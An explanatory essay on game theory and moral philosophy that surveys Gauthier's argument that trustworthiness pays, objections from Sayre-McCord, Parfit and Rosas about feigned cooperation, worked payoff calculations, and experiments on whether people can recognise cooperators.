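# Feigned and genuine cooperation, and whether sincere commitment is rational

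## Gauthier's argument that it pays to be trustworthy

Many agreements would benefit everyone involved, but once one side has worked, paid or disclosed a secret, the other would gain by breaking its word. People who foresee this stay out of such agreements, so nobody benefits. Philosophers and game theorists (who study choices whose results depend on what others choose) have asked whether an agent that needs others' trust does better by being trustworthy or by only appearing so. They have also asked whether a rational agent can sincerely commit to an act that will be against its interests when the time comes. Both questions apply to anyone who can make a promise, including farmers, governments and AI companies.

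The best-known argument that trustworthiness pays comes from the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier. He gave a short version in a Stanford lecture, *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), and the full one in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He addressed it to people who pursue only their own aims and did not ask them to care about anyone else.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The argument starts from a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. They persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. He did this to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

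Gauthier used coins in place of prisoners. Two players each show heads or tails, and neither knows what the other will show. These are the winnings and losses:

| | The other shows heads | The other shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **You show heads** | $2 each | You lose $3, the other wins $3 |
| **You show tails** | You win $3, the other loses $3 | $1 each |

Showing heads means cooperating, and showing tails means defecting, or breaking a cooperative arrangement for one's own gain. If the other player shows heads, you earn $3 with tails and $2 with heads. If the other player shows tails, you earn $1 with tails and lose $3 with heads. Tails is therefore better whatever the other player does. But if both players reason this way, they earn $1 each, when they could have earned $2 each by showing heads. Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise to show heads does not change the payoffs.

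The same order of payoffs also occurs outside parlour games. Gauthier adapted an example from the political scientist Russell Hardin in which ten people can each pay $5 for a unit of some public good, and each unit is worth $1 to each of them. If all pay, everyone ends up $5 ahead. But each person's own payment costs him $5 and returns him $1, so a person who considers only his own return pays nothing and hopes that the others will pay.

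Gauthier thought it too quick to conclude that selfishness defeats itself just because everyone would do better if everyone behaved differently. A selfish player can agree with that and still point out that his own loss comes from the others' choices, which he cannot change. In 1967 Gauthier had written that considerations of advantage could never justify accepting a real disadvantage. By 1983 he believed he had been wrong, but to show it he needed an argument about what each person loses by his own selfishness.

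### The Foole and the sensible knave

The problem is much older than the game. In Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), a character called the Foole asks whether breaking a covenant might sometimes accord with reason, since reason directs each man to his own good. Hobbes worried most about the case in which the other party has already kept their side. David Hume later gave the standard illustration, in which one farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. If the neighbour helps today, what reason does the first farmer have to help tomorrow?

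Hobbes answered that nobody survives outside a state without allies, and that no alliance will take in a known covenant-breaker except by mistake, which nobody can safely count on. Inside a state, the sovereign punishes the breach. In either case, breaking a covenant is not in a person's interest once all the consequences are counted.

Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) presents a more difficult opponent, the sensible knave. The knave agrees that honesty is a good general rule and nearly always follows it, but he makes an exception when he can gain a lot without doing much damage to the social arrangements he relies on. Because he chooses these occasions well, he keeps his good reputation and avoids the exclusion that Hobbes threatened. Hume conceded that he had no argument likely to convince a man who felt no reluctance about such conduct. He appealed to the peace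 of mind that honesty brings, and said that knaves tend to overreach and get caught.

The Foole and the knave keep faith only when they must, and in Gauthier's view so does the person Hobbes recommends. As Zenzinger says in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Hobbes's citizen simply takes a broader view than the Foole of what will happen to him. Without the sovereign and the danger, he would break his word too. Gauthier thought Hobbes should have said that keeping a covenant can be rational even when it brings more loss than gain, provided that one benefits from being the sort of person who keeps covenants. He added that a sovereign is burdensome, so people who could trust one another without one would all be better off. That is true, but as Zenzinger observes, it does not refute Hobbes, who could reply that nothing less burdensome will work.

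### Two kinds of agent

Gauthier therefore asked which disposition is best, rather than which act. A disposition is a settled tendency to choose in a certain way, which an agent has before the occasion for choice arises. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer does, at every choice, what is best for its own aims from then on. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial bargains with others it expects to keep them, even when it would gain more by breaking one.

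Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, distinguishes two parts in the exact definition of a constrained maximizer. First, she is willing to join a common plan if it would leave her no worse off than everyone going their own way, and if her share comes close to what a fair bargain would give her. Second, she does her part if, given how likely the others are to do theirs, she expects more than she would get if nobody cooperated. She is distinctive only in that she does not ask whether she could get still more by cheating.

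In the coin game, a constrained maximizer does better on average by showing heads than the $1 she would get if nobody cooperated, provided she is more than 80 per cent sure that the other player will show heads too. If she is 90 per cent sure, heads has an expected value of $1.50 and tails $2.80. A straightforward maximizer would show tails, but she shows heads and gives up $1.30 in expected value. If she thinks the other player will probably defect, she defects too, so players she can read can't easily exploit her.

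A constrained maximizer also differs from a selfish person who is unusually patient. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, illustrates the difference with a game of many rounds in which both players can foresee the end. Either type may well cooperate for as long as the other does, since a good record helps them in later rounds. In the last round that reason is gone, so the straightforward maximizer defects, while the constrained maximizer still cooperates if she believes her partner is also a constrained maximizer. Gauthier insisted that his argument would hold even for a person who knew she would face the dilemma only once.

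### When everyone can see what you are

In the first case, agents are transparent, meaning that others can read their dispositions with certainty. Half the people in a town are constrained maximizers, the other half are straightforward maximizers, and they meet at random to play the coin game. Constrained maximizers recognize a straightforward maximizer and show him tails. He shows tails to everybody, so he earns $1 every time. A constrained maximizer earns $2 when she meets her own kind and $1 otherwise, or $1.50 on average. Whatever the proportions, she earns more on average than he does if the town has at least one other constrained maximizer, and the same if it has none.

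The straightforward maximizer earns less than the constrained maximizer because others keep him out of the bargains with large profits, even though he makes more profitable choices than she would in the situations he faces. As McClennen writes, her benefit comes entirely from her opportunities to choose, not from the choices themselves.

One might object that a straightforward maximizer does better against either type, for the same reason that tails does better against either side of the coin. Gauthier replied that this treats other people's conduct as independent of one's own character. In a transparent world, they can see that character and decide whether to cooperate based on it.

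The argument still has a gap. When two constrained maximizers meet, each will cooperate if she expects the other to, and each knows this about the other. Mintoff shows that this does not guarantee that either will cooperate, because each may be waiting for the other. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers would be circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell proposed solving the problem with a trait that can be described independently, such as readiness to return a favour when the other person has moved first. Agents who have that trait, and cooperate with exactly those in whom they see it, do end up cooperating.

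Howard Sobel, whose 1965 sketch of the prisoner's dilemma had started Gauthier on this work, raised a second difficulty. Sobel (1987), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, pointed out that Gauthier lets each agent choose a disposition as though everyone else's were already fixed. If other people choose theirs partly in response to hers, the calculation may give a different result. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, likewise concluded that the argument can cover only a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. This situation is common, since newcomers join trades, towns and markets with established habits. But the argument leaves open how such a population would arise among people who were all calculating at once.

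### When they can see only dimly

Gauthier called real people translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but with errors. They fall between transparent agents and opaque ones, whose dispositions others cannot read at all. Game theorists have since used the word slightly differently. For Capraro and Halpern (2016), a translucent player believes that others may detect his switch from one move to another, and that his partner might, for instance, sense his guilt. Gauthier was concerned with the standing disposition behind the move.

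Cooperators may fail to recognise each other and miss a chance to cooperate, or they may mistake a cheat for a fellow cooperator and be exploited. To weigh these errors, Gauthier set the payoff for exploiting someone at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0. The payoff is u'' for mutual cooperation and u' for general non-cooperation, where 0 < u' < u'' < 1. In his argument, r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p is the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q is the chance that a constrained maximizer is exploited when she meets a straightforward maximizer.

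Everyone can count on u' as a starting point. A constrained maximizer meets another with probability r, and with probability p the two succeed, which raises her payoff by u'' − u'. She meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − r, and with probability q she trusts him and loses the u' she would otherwise have had. Her expectation is

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

A straightforward maximizer gains only when he meets a constrained maximizer and she misreads him, which lifts him from u' to 1. Two of his kind together get u'. His expectation is

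u' + rq(1 − u')

Constrained maximization pays when the first sum is larger than the second. Take u' from both, collect the terms with q on one side and divide by rq(u'' − u'), and the condition becomes

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u'))

The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains by exploiting someone with what two cooperators gain by working together. The second is the damage cheats do to cooperators, which grows as cheats become more common.

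If u' is 1/3, u'' is 2/3, and half the population are constrained maximizers, the first term is 2 and the second is 1, so p must be more than three times q. If cooperators succeed with one another 80 per cent of the time and fall for a cheat 20 per cent of the time, p/q is 4. A cooperator then has an expected payoff of 0.433, compared with 0.400 for a cheat.

For people with the same skill at recognition, whether trustworthiness is advantageous depends on how common cooperators are. The ratio of p to q has to exceed only about 2.1 where nine people in ten are cooperators, but it has to exceed 11 where one in ten is, which is impossible with a 20 per cent error rate. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, trustworthiness is advantageous only if more than a third of the population is already trustworthy. Gauthier accordingly claimed only that his agents do better when they form a significant proportion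 of the population and can tell one another from straightforward maximizers reasonably well. He also argued that a population of such agents would be stable, and compared this with the biologist Robert Trivers's claim that a population of reciprocal altruists (animals that return favours) would be genetically stable. On the payoffs used here, the formula supports Gauthier's claim if p is more than twice q, because a lone cheat in a population made up almost wholly of cooperators then does worse than his neighbours.

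People need to judge others more accurately than "better than chance" suggests. The right-hand side is always greater than 1, because exploiting someone always yields more than cooperating with him, so being slightly better than chance at reading others is never enough. The value of p also depends on both people judging correctly. If they judge independently, a p of 0.8 means that each recognises the other about nine times in ten. Finally, p and q tend to rise and fall together, since a person who readily trusts strangers will find more partners but also be cheated more often.

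The model also treats every failed meeting between two cooperators as non-cooperation by both, but one may trust the other, who misreads her and defects. Franssen amended the argument to allow for such accidental exploitation and held that it survived the change, though it failed because of the objection about rational actors described above.

Whether p is high enough and q low enough is an empirical matter, as Gauthier acknowledged. He expected cooperators to get better at reading others and at making themselves readable, because they had so much to gain by it. The obvious reply is that a cheat has just as much reason to get better at disguise. Gauthier granted that pretence may sometimes be the rational policy, but he denied that anyone could show it always is, since other people may be too good at detecting it, or the strain of keeping it up too great. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord developed the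 reply into a full objection, arguing that it is better to seem trustworthy than to be so. Parfit raised a different objection in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. He accepted that a disposition may be worth having but denied that this makes it rational to act on it. *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (Darwall 1986) traces this dispute to two different ideas of what a theory of rationality is for.

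Gauthier eventually gave up the language of maximization. Hurley's review of *Rational Deliberation*, the 2022 collection of Gauthier's essays, describes how Gauthier came to regard it as a dogma that an individual's act is rational only if it maximizes. He replaced maximization with Pareto-optimality, which means that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. On this later view, cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is the rational move if the other player cooperates too. The change does not affect the arithmetic of p and q, and philosophers still use the older names for the two agents.

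### Four stances behind one promise

Two types of agent are enough for the formula but too few to describe what people do when they give their word. In the example of Hume's farmers, the one whose corn is ripe today promises to help the other tomorrow in return for help now.

The farmer who promises to come tomorrow may mean that he will come whatever happens, which is an unconditional commitment. He makes a conditional commitment if he is just as sincere but states terms that release him, for example if the neighbour leaves at noon today or if the river floods. Gauthier's constrained maximizer is closer to this second farmer than to the first, because her cooperation depends on what she expects of her partner. If the farmer promises but has not decided whether to come, and will decide in the morning, he holds a kept option. If he has already decided to stay in bed, he is a feigner, an agent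 that presents itself as a constrained maximizer and plans to defect when defecting benefits it.

In the last two cases, the neighbour hears the same words he would hear from a man who meant them. If both farmers look only to their own advantage when morning comes, both stay at home. But the evening before, they differ in a way that affects translucency. The feigner has a plan to conceal, and his face or talk may give it away. The man who keeps his option open has not knowingly lied. To see through him, the neighbour would have to notice that something is missing, which is probably harder, so q may well be higher for him than for the feigner.

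Gauthier's argument works only if a disposition, once adopted, stays in place. Zenzinger, following Campbell, shows that cooperation otherwise fails. Suppose the second party can drop her cooperative disposition after the first has committed himself. Her preferences have not changed, so she drops it and takes advantage of him. He foresees this and refuses to deal, even though each could read the other's disposition perfectly at the start. Gauthier seems to have had a lasting disposition in mind when he wrote of an honesty that one cannot cast aside once one has adopted it, though Zenzinger judges that he never explicitly argued for it.

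A farmer who commits to turning up unless the river floods can look, from outside, like one who keeps open the option of staying home, since either may fail to turn up without having planned to. But the first farmer settled his exception in advance, and his neighbour can check it by looking at the river. The second will decide in the morning, by whatever then seems best to him.

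## The agent who only seems trustworthy: Sayre-McCord's objection

Gauthier's constrained maximizer gets into profitable bargains because her neighbours believe she will keep her word. They cannot inspect her disposition, so they judge it by her face, her talk and what they have heard about her. Someone who gave them the same evidence without having the disposition would get into the same bargains, and could then break them. Sayre-McCord (1989) raised this objection to *Morals by Agreement* (1986) in *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral*.

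As Rosas (2013), in *Rationality and Deceit*, reports the objection, translucent people leave one another room for deceit, and Gauthier did not take proper account of what self-interested people would do with that room. In steps, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A constrained maximizer profits from her disposition only because others let her into their bargains.
2. Others decide whom to let in by how a person appears to them.
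3. A person who appears trustworthy therefore gets into the same bargains whether he is trustworthy or not.
4. Once inside, a trustworthy person keeps faith even when a breach would pay, and a person who only appears trustworthy does not.
5. So the appearance brings the benefits, and the real disposition adds only the cost of keeping faith.
6. Someone who pursues only his own aims should therefore cultivate the appearance, and should acquire the disposition only if he cannot get the appearance without it.

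Rosas also credits Sayre-McCord with the view that cultivating a moral reputation for gain is "essentially deceptive". The deception is present even while the person behaves perfectly. A shopkeeper may give correct change for nineteen years so that his customers will trust him with their savings in the twentieth. He misleads them from the start, because they take the correct change as a sign of a commitment to honesty that he lacks.

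Parfit had made a similar remark in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He wrote that it may be good for us to be trustworthy, but that it would be even better to appear trustworthy and remain "prudent", his word for straightforwardly self-interested. Others would still include us in their agreements, and we would break our promises whenever we expected to benefit.

Gauthier was aware of the danger and insisted that constrained maximization is not "straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise". MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, cites this line as a sign that Gauthier had in mind a real constraint on the pursuit of one's preferences. But saying that trustworthiness differs from its imitation does not show that a self-interested person should prefer real trustworthiness.

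### How good a feigner has to be

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every case and better in some. Seeming trustworthy dominates being trustworthy if people trust a feigner exactly as often as they trust an honest person, if the appearance is no harder for the feigner to keep up, and if nobody punishes the breach afterwards. When a partner cooperates, the feigner gets the full reward for exploiting someone, which is larger than the honest person's reward for mutual cooperation. When a partner defects, the feigner loses nothing, while the honest person may have trusted the partner and been left with the worst payoff.

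Sayre-McCord's objection fails if people are transparent, as Gauthier imagines, because nobody can then look trustworthy without being so. If people are opaque, everyone looks alike, so looking trustworthy is easy but gets nobody into a bargain. A feigner does best between these extremes, where appearances are reliable enough for people to act on them but his own appearance misleads them.

The agent who only seems trustworthy does not have to be indistinguishable from an honest person. In the earlier example, where half the population are constrained maximizers, a cooperator can expect 0.433 per meeting.

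Now a single feigner arrives, who passes for a cooperator with probability s. Half his meetings are with cooperators, and each time he passes, his payoff rises from 1/3, for general non-cooperation, to 1, for exploiting someone. His expectation is

1/3 + (1/2) × s × (2/3) = 1/3 + s/3

This is more than 0.433 when s is above 0.3, so he does as well as an honest person even if seven in ten cooperators can see through him.

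In Gauthier's symbols, feigning pays when

s > [p(u'' − u') − q u'(1 − r)/r] / (1 − u')

If nine people in ten are cooperators, the threshold for how often a feigner must pass rises from 0.30 to 0.39, because honest people then seldom meet a cheat. If only one in three is a cooperator, it falls to 0.20. If instead cooperators never miss one another and never fall for an ordinary cheat, it rises only to 0.50. The payoffs can matter more: if mutual cooperation is worth 0.9 instead of 2/3, and nothing else in the original example changes, the threshold rises to 0.58. Feigning is most tempting where a breach brings much more than honest cooperation does.

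All these figures are for a single feigner, whose presence does not change how the others behave. A population with many feigners needs a different calculation.

### Whether people are translucent enough

Gauthier replied that we are too translucent to always hide our intentions while negotiating, so on balance we would do better to be trustworthy than only to seem so.

For this reply to succeed, others must do more than read us better than chance. If cooperators catch a feigner 60 per cent of the time, he still passes 40 per cent of the time and can expect 0.467. They would have to catch him at least 70 per cent of the time for honesty to be worthwhile in this example. Experiments are needed to find out how often people actually catch a cheat.

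People can also differ widely from the average. Suppose that nine people in ten would pass as cooperators 15 per cent of the time if they tried to cheat, and the tenth would pass 65 per cent of the time. The average is 20 per cent, the rate at which cooperators fall for cheats in the example. Most people in this town should be honest, but the one in ten who is good at feigning can expect 0.55 from it, well above the cooperator's 0.433.

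Parfit used differences in how well people can deceive to argue against Gauthier's definition of a rational disposition. Gauthier had called a disposition rational if having it makes one's life go at least as well as having any other humanly possible disposition would. Some people can surely appear trustworthy while staying prudent. Parfit argued that the definition therefore makes trustworthiness irrational even for hopeless liars, although it is the best disposition they can actually have. Gauthier could avoid this by comparing only the dispositions each person is able to have, as he seems to do elsewhere, but he would then have to accept that feigning is rational for a good liar.

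Gauthier later gave up the claim that we cannot deceive others, and argued instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh the losses from keeping some promises that one could have broken undetected. Parfit asked what those benefits are if insincerity would go unnoticed. Peace of mind and a good conscience are real benefits, but he thought them insufficient for Gauthier's purposes. Gauthier also observed that a generally trustworthy person can still make the occasional insincere promise. As Parfit says, that means sincere people lose less, but it doesn't show that anyone gains by being sincere. He concluded that Gauthier's distinctive argument needs the earlier assumption that we could not rationally hope to deceive others. This looks right, at least for readers who share the egoist's starting point.

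### What pretence costs

The calculation so far leaves out the effort of deceiving people. If learning and keeping up the deceit takes c off the feigner's payoff in each meeting, s has to exceed 0.3 + 3c.

| Chance of passing (s) | Feigner's payoff before costs | Cost per meeting at which he only equals a cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.400 | Already behind |
| 0.3 | 0.433 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.067 |
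| 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.167 |
| 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.233 |

A one-time loss matters less to the feigner the more people he meets. Suppose that learning to pass as trustworthy half the time sets him back 1, as much as the whole difference between exploiting someone and being exploited. He gains 0.067 more per meeting than a cooperator does, so he recovers the loss after 15 meetings.

A person could put the same effort into becoming a better cooperator. In the example, raising s by ten percentage points earns a cheat 0.033 more per meeting. A cooperator gains 0.017 from raising p by ten points and another 0.017 from lowering q by ten, but she starts ahead. If every point takes the same effort and she has to improve p and q separately, she stays ahead until each of them has improved by 20 points in total, and after that the cheat leads. If a single skill improves both p and q, she leads until he has improved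 by 30 points, but by then she has no errors left to remove and can't earn more than 0.5, while he can still improve. So on these payoffs, someone who can change only a little should work on being a good cooperator, and someone who can put in a great deal of effort should work on deceit.

Seeming trustworthy is probably harder for a feigner than for an honest person, because the feigner has to invent what the honest person only has to show, and keep it consistent from one conversation to the next. If he gets through any one conversation four times in five, and each conversation is a separate risk, he gets through five of them only about a third of the time. With a sixth, his chances drop to 26 per cent, and he would have done better to be honest. Gauthier's remark about the strain of pretence is most convincing for long, close relationships, where people see a great deal of one another.

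The strain is much lighter for someone who merely keeps his options open, because he has no plan to hide. His s is probably higher and his c lower, though his partner may lose just as much.

Someone can also avoid the strain by being trustworthy only for a time. Parfit pointed out that Gauthier shows, at most, that trustworthiness is in our interests while we negotiate. If we can break a promise secretly and swiftly, it would be better to lose the disposition just long enough to do it. Zenzinger raised this same difficulty about lasting dispositions.

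MacIntosh considers two ways of making an agent's cooperative disposition last. It might be a mechanism she cannot revoke, in which case she has rationally arranged to behave irrationally later. Or it might be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference, strong enough to outweigh the gains from cheating. He favours the second, on which cooperating is no longer a sacrifice by her own standards. This removes the disadvantage that the fifth step of the objection attributes to real trustworthiness. It is less help to someone who has not yet acquired the preference, because he judges by what he wants now, which is the larger payoff.

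The evolutionary biologist Richard Alexander proposed another way pretence might become easier. In his theory, as Rosas discusses it, conscious deceivers tend to give themselves away, so natural selection made people deceive themselves too. We are convincing because we believe in our own good nature. Alexander held that we have no genuine altruism towards anyone outside our close family, and that our praise of fairness helps to conceal this. Rosas argues that this explanation is circular, because self-deception could help people win partners only if those partners already valued fairness, so it cannot explain why anyone came to value it. His criticism still allows the more modest claim that some people pass as trustworthy because they sincerely misjudge themselves.

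So far, a feigner whom someone sees through has lost only that one bargain. Suppose instead that his first victim warns everybody. The feigner gains 2/3 once and earns 1/3 per meeting from then on, while a cooperator earns 0.1 more than that each time and overtakes him by the seventh meeting. This calculation assumes that people meet repeatedly. Joseph Heath noted in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) that many readers, including Sayre-McCord, interpret Gauthier's translucent people as meeting repeatedly too.

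Gauthier cannot rely on it, because his argument was supposed to work for people who meet only once. Parfit objected that if we defend honesty by saying that breaches never stay secret, we return to the ancient claim that honesty is the best policy and lose what was new in Gauthier. Repetition also does not stop a patient cheat. Rosas describes one who plans the last round in advance, behaves well until then, takes a large profit and disappears. Heath defines an ordinary maximizer in a repeated game as someone who cooperates conditionally and defects only when this will not make others less likely to cooperate with him, which closely fits Hume's sensible knave.

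### What wary partners can do

Gauthier counted on cooperators to become better at detection, but they gain very little from this when feigners are rare. If one person in a thousand is a feigner, a cooperator meets one about once in a thousand meetings and loses at most 1/3 when she does, so complete protection is worth about 0.0003 per meeting to her. The feigner's skill is worth hundreds of times more to him, so he has a much stronger reason to improve it than she has to improve her detection.

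Cooperators can share the work of detecting defectors. In *Translucency, assortation, and information pooling* (2007), Kai Spiekermann modelled one-shot public-goods games in which cooperators can raise their chances of playing with each other. He found that even weak translucency is enough if they pool their information and exclude defectors, and computer simulations confirmed this. Pooling may help because a majority is right more often than a single observer. If each observer judges a stranger correctly 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 observers will be right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85 per cent.

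The arithmetic is valid only if the observers make their mistakes independently. With a clumsy cheat they may well do so, since one may notice a hesitation and another a contradiction. But a skilled feigner can give all 25 the same false impression, and then their vote is no more reliable than one observer's judgment. They would learn more by comparing how he has treated each of them than by comparing their impressions of him.

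Heath argued that Gauthier's condition is far more demanding than Gauthier suggested. Each player must be able to read the other's disposition, and how well each can do this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

The coin game from the previous section shows why. Ann and Ben are both constrained maximizers, and each will show heads only if more than 80 per cent sure that the other will. Ann can see that Ben is a cooperator. But he will cooperate only if he recognises her as one too, and she puts the chance of that at 70 per cent, so she shows tails. Suppose Ben does recognise her as a cooperator, but knows that she doubts it. He expects her to show tails, so he does the same. They get $1 each instead of $2, even though each has judged the other's character correctly.

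Feigners can do damage without fooling anyone. Once people know that some cheats pass as trustworthy, but not how often or with whom, honest people have reason to doubt how well others can recognize their honesty. They may then turn down bargains that both sides would have kept.

However, *Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (2025) counts against assuming that people would always trust one another more if they knew more about one another's suspicions. In its model, players hold beliefs about how likely a partner is to be honest. In one version, both these beliefs and the losses from trusting a defector are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Common knowledge of the beliefs makes cooperation more likely when the players think honesty is improbable, but when they think it is probable, they cooperate more if their beliefs are diverse. This does not contradict Heath, whose condition concerns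 powers of detection and whether the players' problem has a solution at all.

Because Gauthier's defence of honesty rests on the risk of detection, it gives the least protection to the people who most need it, those who are bad at detecting deception. Suppose an antiques dealer can pass off a fake to one expert in ten and to seven tourists in ten. With the payoffs used here, he should be honest with the experts and only look honest to the tourists. The tourists have done nothing to deserve this, and a fake harms them as much as it would harm an expert. The dealer also has a reason to keep them ignorant, for instance by discouraging second opinions.

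### Rosas's case against self-interest

Rosas concludes from the possibility of deceit that self-interest cannot make us moral, however rational we are. In his thought experiment, everybody in a world of selfish, rational and transparent people cooperates, because a partner would see any second thoughts and defect. This world looks exactly like a moral one, but nobody in it cares about anybody else.

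Then everyone becomes translucent. Each person has a reason to give misleading signs, and as people get better at this, their judgements of one another get worse, until those judgements are right less often than chance. Cooperating with those who look cooperative is then no longer worthwhile. Cooperation dies out, and deceit no longer has a purpose because there is nobody left to exploit.

Rosas thinks that cooperation survives among translucent people only if a substantial proportion of them want to treat others fairly for its own sake. These people will not manipulate the signs they give, even when they would gain by it, so others can learn to tell real fairness from imitation. Selfish deceivers can then exploit the trust that fair people make possible. He offers the hypothesis that natural selection produced the disposition to fairness together with the ability to recognise it.

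One step of the thought experiment is doubtful, because people who found that trustworthy-looking partners usually cheated them would stop judging by looks, and their accuracy should then settle at chance rather than stay below it. This hardly helps Gauthier, since his condition on p and q requires accuracy well above chance. A more serious problem is that Rosas lets deception improve but not detection. He did not simulate the contest between them, and a verbal argument is not enough to determine which would win.

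His conclusion is also too strong to hold for everyone he applies it to. In the worked example, a selfish person who would pass as trustworthy less than 30 per cent of the time does better by being trustworthy, and she can see this without valuing fairness. But her reason depends on her being a poor liar among people who are good at spotting lies. If she gets better at lying, or moves to a town where people are easier to fool, she has a selfish reason to change, while someone who values fairness for its own sake would still have the same reason to keep her word.

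## Experiments on whether people can recognise cooperators

Gauthier thought people were perceptive enough about one another to make trustworthiness advantageous, but he had no measurements. Psychologists and economists have measured this perceptiveness, usually by letting strangers talk, having them play a prisoner's dilemma once, and comparing how they expected one another to play with how they played.

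### Half an hour of conversation

*The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation*, by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan (1993), reports the best-known of these experiments. Frank, an economist, had argued that emotions such as sympathy and guilt make people honest and show on their faces in ways that are hard to fake. The researchers put 99 students into groups of three strangers. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing what game would follow, and could make any promises. Each student then played once with each of the other two, without learning their choices, and predicted what each would do. Mutual cooperation paid $2 each and mutual defection $1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got $3 and the cooperator got nothing. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these payoffs match those in the earlier example.

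The students cooperated 74 per cent of the time. Partners who predicted cooperation were right 81 per cent of the time, and those who predicted defection were right 57 per cent of the time.

The students were right in about 76 per cent of their predictions. Someone who predicted cooperation as often as they did, but at random, would have been right about 65 per cent of the time, so Frank and his colleagues concluded that people can recognise cooperators. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012), in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?*, objected to this comparison because someone who predicted cooperation every time would have been right 74 per cent of the time.

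The objection is fair if the aim is to be right as often as possible. But Gauthier's cooperator has to tell people apart, and a person who expects everyone to cooperate never avoids a cheat. The relevant measure is therefore how much more often she trusts cooperators than defectors. The students in this experiment did notice a difference, but they still expected cooperation from 60 per cent of the defectors, compared with 89 per cent of the cooperators.

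Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, used a measure that avoids the dispute about guessing. They divided the odds that a player predicts cooperation from a cooperator by the odds that she predicts it from a defector. This odds ratio is 1 if she cannot tell the two apart and higher if she can. On the figures above, the ratio for Frank's students was about 5.5.

Jeannette Brosig (2002) had pairs of German students talk for ten minutes before playing a prisoner's dilemma, with three different partners in turn. Sparks and colleagues reanalysed her data and ran three new experiments. The first found no evidence that players could recognise cooperators. Sparks and colleagues wondered whether small changes in method were responsible, so they designed the second to follow the original study more closely, and players did somewhat better than chance.

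| Experiment | People | Talk before the game | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.6 |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | 25 minutes, in threes or fours | 0.9 |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | 30 minutes, in threes | 2.2 |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes, in pairs or threes | 4.0 |

Sparks and colleagues pooled these four experiments with Frank's and one by Lawrence Reed and colleagues (2012), for a total of 702 participants. The odds ratio was 2.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. Results differed between the experiments by more than chance would explain, so the average may not hold for any particular setting. The average also leaves out players who openly said they would defect, which is right for this purpose because they weren't feigning cooperation.

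An odds ratio of 2.19 indicates modest skill at recognising cooperators. At that level, people who trust 80 per cent of cooperators also trust about 65 per cent of defectors.

### Small talk and a television show

In these six experiments, the players knew about the game while they talked, so anyone who meant to defect had a plan to hide. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) removed that feature in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*. They told 105 American students only that the study was about small talk. After the students had talked for ten minutes in groups of three, each unexpectedly had to decide whether to keep $3 or give it to a partner, who would receive double.

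The students gave the money away 66 per cent of the time, and their guesses about one another were no better than chance. Other students watched the conversations on video. Those who knew about the game beforehand did no better, and those who didn't know did significantly better than chance only when judging people of the opposite sex. One positive result among many comparisons is weak evidence that onlookers have an advantage. The researchers also counted how often people crossed their arms, leaned back, or touched their hands or face, which David DeSteno and colleagues (2012) had linked to selfish play. None of these movements predicted who would defect.

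The defectors in this experiment had formed no plan while they talked, and in this way they resembled someone who keeps his options open. The result therefore fits the suspicion that keeping one's options open is harder to notice than planning a betrayal, but does not establish it, because Manson's students also talked for only a third as long as Frank's and had no occasion to make promises. DeSteno's team had also found that people who met face to face predicted play in an unannounced game better than people who chatted online.

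The students may also have had less consistent dispositions to detect than Gauthier supposed. In an earlier analysis of the same conversations, Manson's team had found that students cooperated more with partners who had attractive faces, and that students with higher scores for psychopathic traits were less likely to cooperate with partners who had often interrupted them. Someone whose cooperation depends on a partner's looks or manners does not have a single disposition that every partner could detect.

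Laboratory stakes are small, and people may not bother to lie convincingly for a few dollars. Belot and colleagues therefore used a Dutch television quiz in which the last two contestants talked to each other, then each chose to share or grab a prize with a median value of €1,683. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that contestant took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. Across 69 episodes, contestants shared 43 per cent of the time.

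Belot's team showed episodes to 169 people, mostly students, and paid them for accurate estimates of how likely each contestant was to share. The observers' average estimate was 43 per cent for the show as a whole but 52 per cent for the particular contestants they saw, so they tended to find individual contestants more trustworthy than people in general. Their estimates were 7 percentage points higher for contestants who went on to share than for those who grabbed. When the team reduced each estimate to a yes or no, the observers were right 52 per cent of the time.

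The observers missed much of the information in what contestants said. Contestants who promised to share without being asked kept their word 73 per cent of the time, while only 28 per cent of those who made no explicit promise shared. Contestants without an explicit promise usually talked about their plans for the money or remarked that sharing is good, so they could take the prize without having lied. Despite the gap in sharing rates, a volunteered promise raised the observers' estimates by only about 5 points, and the observers could not tell which of these promises were false.

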